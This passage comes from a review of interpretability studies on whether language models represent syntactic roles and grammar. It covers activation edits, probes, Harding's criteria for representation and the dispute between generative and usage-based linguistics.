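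The experiments with varied sentences can separate syntactic role from position, and at the full stop they favour position. McCoy and colleagues got different results when they examined the other tokens in GPT-OSS-20B. They asked the model to turn sentences into passives, questions or the present tense, and replaced its activations at every token of the sentence, in every layer. This time the model itself produced the output. Syntactic roles worked best, though position was nearly as good on these three tasks. The small advantage of the syntactic scheme could be partly due to its having somewhat more roles.

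In the successful scheme, each token's activation contained all the words so far, and a word's role depended on both its own position and the current token's position. "Spy" therefore had one role vector in the activation at "helped" and another at "poet", so there was no single vector for "subject". The passive task had 1,130 such roles.

A more direct test used pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two positions but change its syntactic role in opposite ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place shifts it from the noun after "behind" to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move shifts it from the object to the noun after "behind". If the edits changed only position, the edit made for one sentence should also work on the other.

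| Task | Extra phrase | Success with the matching edit | Success with the other edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | prepositional phrase | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| Present tense | prepositional phrase | 100% | 0–7% |
| Passive | relative clause | 99–100% | 0–53% |
| Present tense | relative clause | 98–100% | 4–61% |

Position alone cannot explain these results, but position combined with neighbouring words still could. In the sentences with "behind", one edit moves the adjective from after a preposition to after a verb, and the other does the reverse. In the relative-clause pairs, by contrast, both moves begin or end after the same verb, and some of the mismatched edits worked. The roles tested belong to adjectives, so the test doesn't establish the same thing for subject nouns.

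These edits also showed where GPT-OSS stores a word's identity and its role. Changing only the activation at a word's own token replaced the word almost as effectively as changing the activations at all later tokens too. Moving a word to another role succeeded substantially less often unless the activations at other tokens were also changed. A word's identity is therefore fairly local, while information about its role is spread across the sentence, so an analysis of only the subject noun's activation would miss much of the role information.

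Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, separated position from thematic role. Their sentences, which include passives, clefts and relative clauses, use the same noun as agent or patient and place it before or after the other noun. Linear probes on the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models identified the noun's role with near-perfect accuracy, even for pairs of nouns absent from the probes' training data.

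A probe that used only word order would be right half the time on these sentences, so the models must represent something more. But the probes were trained and tested on the same constructions, so they could have learned a separate cue for each, such as "by" in the passive. It is also unclear whether the models use this information. Dawlah and colleagues fitted a role direction for each noun and pushed the activations along it. These pushes had no more effect on which noun the models treated as the agent than control pushes of the same strength.

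### Why overall similarity can hide the roles

These results seem to conflict with Denning and colleagues' finding that activations at the full stop barely reflect who did what to whom, but the studies measured different things. A few extreme coordinates cannot explain the difference in results, because Denning's and McCoy's teams both rescaled every coordinate before their analyses.

Denning and colleagues compared whole activations by cosine similarity. In a tensor product, this similarity depends on how much the role vectors overlap. Suppose the word vectors are at right angles and of equal length, the role vectors are also of equal length, and the cosine between the roles is $\rho$. Then

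$$\cos(\text{dog chases cat},\ \text{cat chases dog}) = \rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.95, the two sentences have a similarity of 0.95, but unbinding still recovers the subject exactly. A trained decoder can do the same by amplifying the small difference between the roles. Noise in the activations makes this harder, so a high similarity suggests that the roles are less robust.

A tensor product would also explain why their linear classifier, which used the difference between two activations, did little better than chance. The difference between a sentence and its reversal is

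$$(f_{\text{dog}} - f_{\text{cat}}) \otimes (r_{\text{subj}} - r_{\text{obj}})$$

The difference between the two sentences' representations points in a different direction for every pair of nouns, and swapping the sentences reverses its sign. No single direction works for all pairs, which is what a linear classifier needs. The decoder and Zhang and McCoy's probes had an easier task, since they only had to identify the noun in a given place.

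The studies agree on the remaining difference, which is between thematic roles and word order. If the full stop mainly stores words with their positions, "The author saved the lawyer" should be very similar to "The lawyer saved the author", because three of the five words are in the same place. The passive "The author was saved by the lawyer" should be less similar to "The lawyer saved the author", because only the first "the" is in the same place. Denning and colleagues observed this ranking.

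## Does this evidence show that models represent grammar?

Researchers who say that a model "represents" plural subjects may mean different things. In machine learning, people often call any internal activation a representation, so the word implies almost nothing. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for states that help explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns this stricter sense into tests for language models.

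### Three conditions for a representation

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activation for a particular sentence can be wrong about the property.

Harding considers these criteria building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition, but suggests that language researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

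The Information criterion is the easiest to meet. Let $Z$ be the number of the subject, singular or plural, and $h$ the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the subject's number before we look at the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. The expected loss of a probe can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits.

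A model can have such information without using it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that more features in Pythia-70M mark plural nouns than affect the verb. The extra features carry information about number but fail the Use criterion for agreement.

To test whether a model uses a property, Harding describes an idealised ablation that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain, while probes for all other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "The man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about number should move both towards 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence of use, because the singular verb would still be far more likely than the plural.

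Keeping the other properties constant is especially important for syntax. An intervention meant to remove the grammatical number of "man" could also disrupt the model's information about which words depend on which. The model might then produce the wrong verb form because it could no longer identify the subject, and we would wrongly conclude that the intervention had removed the number.

Misrepresenting a word's part of speech is different from lacking information about it. Harding imagines a case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun, and changing nothing else, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

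Ordinary activation patching is a slightly different test. Harding points out that it shows what would happen if the activation had the value it has in the source sentence, which the model may also have misrepresented.

### Does an agreement feature meet the conditions?

Feature 4:attn:429 in Pythia-70M is a good test case because Solinsky and Pakhomov examined both its normal behaviour and an error it contributes to. After a plural main subject, the feature stays active on the following words and promotes plural verbs.

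The feature clearly carries information about number. But in a phrase such as "The birds that I saw eating the worms", "birds" is the main subject, the first noun and the second word, so the feature carries the same information about all three.

There is also good evidence that the model uses the feature, since changing it changes the verb. But removing the feature is not an ablation in Harding's sense. Because singular is the default in Pythia, setting the feature to zero probably replaces "plural" with "singular" instead of leaving the number uncertain. Setting it to an intermediate value would be closer to an ablation. A stricter test would also check that probes for other properties, such as which noun is the subject, still give the same results.

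The error occurs after "The lawyers that the minister", where "lawyers" keeps the feature active although the next verb should agree with "minister". Removing the feature there looks like the correction of a misrepresentation, but whether it is one depends on what the feature represents:

| What the feature might represent | Is it accurate at "minister"? | Where the error arises |
|---|---|---|
| the main subject is plural | yes | in later layers, which apply the number to the wrong verb |
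| the first noun is plural | yes | in later layers, which apply the number to the wrong verb |
| the next verb's subject is plural | no | in the feature's own value |

The experiment supports the third description only if we already have reason to reject the other two. An error in which the model treats a distractor as the main subject would be more decisive. If the feature sometimes became active after "The lawyer near the ministers", and the model then predicted "are", the feature would misrepresent the main subject's number. Turning it off should restore "is". Researchers could start looking for a similar unit in Pythia-1B with the sentences that model gets wrong.

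Harding accepts that it may sometimes be indeterminate which of two closely correlated properties a model represents. But being the main subject can be separated from being the first noun, because in "At the office, the guards" the first noun is "office" and the main subject is "guards". Being a subject is a relation between a word and its clause, and the same three criteria can be applied to relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies them to a network with a variable for whether two faces have the same expression, and shows that the network can misrepresent this relation.

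*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the Misrepresentation criterion and objects that defining representation relative to a task makes claims about what a model represents less general. Without the Misrepresentation criterion, 4:attn:429 would qualify more easily, but we would lose one of the best ways to find out what it represents. The objection about generality has some force, since we usually want to know whether a model represents subjects at all. But tasks do seem to matter, because Hanna and Mueller found that Gemma uses almost entirely different features to continue a sentence and to answer a question about it. A feature could therefore represent a role for one task and be irrelevant to the other.

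### From a sensitive unit to a grammatical rule

Even a unit that met all three criteria for subjects would not show that a model has a grammar. We can distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Some units are sensitive to roles | A unit responds differently to the same word in different roles |
| The model has reusable role categories | The same state marks a role for many words and in many constructions |
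| The model follows rules over those categories | Whatever depends on a role in the grammar also depends on that state in the model |

A unit can be sensitive to roles in a very limited way, for example by responding only to "I" as a subject after "and". The adjective edits in GPT-OSS-20B are fairly good evidence of sensitivity to roles, because moving a word between the same two positions required different edits depending on the word's role.

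More evidence is needed to show that models represent reusable grammatical categories. The filler–gap directions in Pythia are the best candidates so far because they transfer to new constructions, but a filler is a different category from a subject. For subjects, different kinds of agreement share fewer than half of their most important units.

The claim about rules is the least tested. In "The guards near the doctor want to protect themselves", the role of "guards" as subject determines the form of "want", who is to do the protecting, and whom "themselves" refers to. A model could handle these with separate heuristics, such as copying number from the first noun not introduced by a preposition and linking "themselves" to the last plural noun. If it instead applies rules to a single category of subject, an intervention that makes it treat "doctor" as the subject should change all three. The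 model should predict "wants", then "himself" or "herself", and should answer that the doctor wants to protect somebody. An experiment that measures only the verb can't distinguish a general rule from a heuristic for verbs.

On a more permissive view of rule-following, grammatical theory might accurately describe what a model does even if no part of the model corresponds to the rule. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend this kind of view, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". People believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although most have never thought about it and probably have no particular brain state for it. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that the same is plausibly true of the objects that linguistic theory describes, both in brains and in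 language models.

This position is reasonable, and a model's mechanism shouldn't have to be tidier than a brain's. But the choice of test sentences is just as important, because only sentences in which the subject and the first noun differ in number can show which of the two the model makes the verb agree with.

### What the models' success means for linguistic theory

Much of the interest in these questions comes from a dispute about generative linguistics, the tradition Noam Chomsky started. Generative linguists describe a language as a formal system that builds structured sentences, and many believe that children are innately disposed to learn such systems.

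The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues that language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn to produce grammatical text without any built-in grammar. He regards the models themselves as serious theories of language. Other researchers deny that predicting text well makes a model a theory of human grammar. Roni Katzir replied that the models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition, partly because they don't separate what is grammatical from what is merely likely. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), Kodner, Payne and Heinz object that children learn from far less language than models do, and that a scientific theory must explain as well as predict.

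The critics are right that a trained network itself needs explaining, and examining its internals doesn't change that. Solinsky and Pakhomov hope that researchers can extract a working theory of syntax from such networks, which would be a theory in the critics' sense. But Solinsky and Pakhomov also consider it almost certain that the networks process language completely differently from the brain, so the result might be a theory of how Pythia produces English.

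*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) takes a middle view, rejecting both the claim that models reveal nothing about human language and the claim that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2026 with 25 commentaries, many of them critical. *You can't be neutral on a moving train* (Heinz and Rawski) disputes that this position is a middle ground.

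Some critics deny that models have anything like a grammar. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language depends on an internal system that generates hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can still learn to represent more than strings. Children, for example, hear a stream of sound but can represent more than sound. A grammar can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical.

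The evidence from inside the models supports Futrell and Mahowald on this point. A direction found in questions also works in clefts, which should not happen if models could represent only strings. But their claim that models "do represent hierarchical structure" goes further than the results in this report justify. They support it partly with features that work across languages, but the ones Brinkmann and colleagues found concern number and tense, which don't require a hierarchy. Futrell and Mahowald themselves warn that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there.

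Other critics could accept that models represent grammar and still doubt that this is relevant to people. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal theory explains both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than models do. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, uses neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how its hardware implements them. Resnik considers language models unconvincing as models of people at every level, though useful as tools.

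To illustrate the problem, Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written, and asks why the mechanisms in their brains should correspond to ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists would learn a lot from the aliens whether or not they do. They compare this to dolphins who study how animals catch prey and get some sharks to examine. Sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use sound, but the comparison would show the dolphins which parts of their own method are necessary for catching prey.

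The best reason for linguists to study circuits is probably that the results could bear on theories of human grammar, though no single result could settle much. Futrell and Mahowald say it would be a striking success for generative linguistics if a learner with few built-in assumptions arrived at the structures linguists had proposed. Finding a general category for subjects in a model would be a result of this kind, but it would also weaken the argument that people must be born with those structures. If a fluent model had no such category, that would show that fluency does not require one. Children might still have one, perhaps because they have to learn from much less language.

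Models can also have more built-in structure than usual. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a network first trained on many artificial languages drawn from a generative theory of syllable structure. It could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. McCoy concludes that language models are compatible with both generative theories and their rivals, and that existing models may have acquired similar biases from their architecture or from training on computer code. Fluency alone therefore doesn't show which kind of theory is right.

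### Single neurons in the human brain

*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (Cai, Kfir and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) provides a more direct comparison with people. The researchers recorded 579 single neurons in eight epilepsy patients during natural conversation, and used language-processing models to analyse the nearly 2,000 sentences that the patients spoke. Some neurons tracked parts of speech or the grammatical relations between words, while others tracked larger syntactic structures. About 9.2% responded to part of speech and very few to both syntax and meaning, according to a news report by 季 (2026), *大脑如何构建句子？* ("How does the brain build sentences?"). The study shows that grammatical information can be spread over many specialised cells in a brain too, so its spread over many units in a model is no reason to deny that the model represents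 grammar. It doesn't show that brains and models use the same mechanism. The recordings bear on Harding's Information criterion but not on Use, because they don't show what would happen to a sentence if a neuron's activity changed. Roles are hard to separate from words in conversation, since "I" is nearly always a subject. The neurons also became active up to a second before the word, when a speaker may already know what role it will have, but a model that has just read "The keys" doesn't have this information.

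Critics often complain that comparing models with larger brain areas relates one black box to another. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) respond by predicting brain activity from sparse features instead of whole activation vectors. This makes the predictions easier to interpret, but only if the features' labels are correct. If a feature labelled "subject" actually responds to the words "I" and "we", its success in predicting brain activity would be evidence about pronouns rather than subjects.

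### Would a mixture of word and role count as grammar?

Usage-based linguists would dispute our assumption so far that dependence on particular words is evidence against grammar. They hold that grammatical structure emerges from the statistics of language use. On this view, a speaker's category of subjects could grow out of many familiar phrases, such as "I think" and "the dog ate", and apply more strongly to words that often occur in them. We should then expect roughly what we see in a unit that responds strongly to "dogs" and weakly to "tarpaulins" when each is a subject.

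Such a unit is still different from one that responds to a token. The table gives made-up activations for four kinds of unit:

| The unit responds to | "dogs" as subject | "dogs" as object | "tarpaulins" as subject | "tarpaulins" as object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the token "dogs" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "dogs" as a subject | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a graded category of subjects | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| an all-or-nothing category of subjects | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

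We can describe the activation for word $w$ in role $r$ as a sum of three parts:

$$a(w, r) = \alpha_w + \beta_r + \gamma_{w,r}$$

Here $\alpha_w$ depends only on the word, $\beta_r$ only on the role, and $\gamma_{w,r}$ on the combination. For a pure token unit, only $\alpha_w$ varies. A unit for "dogs" as a subject has a large $\gamma_{w,r}$ for that combination. A unit encodes a category of subjects, graded or not, if $\beta_r$ is higher for subjects than for objects. Only this difference carries over to a word that the model has never encountered in the role, so researchers should estimate it on words that were not used to find the unit.

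A large $\alpha_w$ or $\gamma_{w,r}$ is therefore not necessarily evidence against a model representing grammar. For example, the effect of the filler–gap directions depends partly on whether the filler is "who" or "what". Under a strict generative reading, this dependence is a flaw in the supposed syntactic unit, but under a usage-based reading the unit is a graded category, which is consistent with the lexical boost in people.

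The usage-based reading is too easy to defend if any mixture of word and role counts as support for it. It should at least predict which mixtures occur. If categories develop from use, units should generalise best from constructions that are frequent and contain many different words. The filler–gap results for Pythia fit this prediction only loosely, and those from Desai and Nair's smaller model go against it.

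Researchers also disagree about how far language models are usage-based. Futrell and Mahowald regard them as a success for the usage-based tradition, because they learn from how words are distributed in text and still acquire some hierarchical structure. They also report an objection from Bunzeck and colleagues that usage involves interaction between people, which a model trained only on text doesn't have. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, warns against judging models by how well they fit any one theory of language. This warning also applies to the search for subject units, because a model might group words in a way that helps it predict text but doesn't match any category linguists have named.

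Graded activations and discrete rules may also describe the same system. McCoy's network learned from a generative theory in which some languages are impossible. It could eventually learn these languages, but needed far more examples than for possible ones. McCoy suggests that the network could be a genuine mixture of generative and usage-based ideas, or graded at the level of its algorithm and discrete in a more abstract, idealised description.

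For syntactic roles, we could choose between these interpretations by checking whether the gradations affect behaviour. Suppose a unit's activation for subjects varies from 3 to 5. If the model produces the right verb whenever the activation is above 2, an all-or-nothing category would describe its behaviour as well as a graded one. If errors instead became more frequent as the activation fell from 5 to 3, only the graded description would predict that increase.
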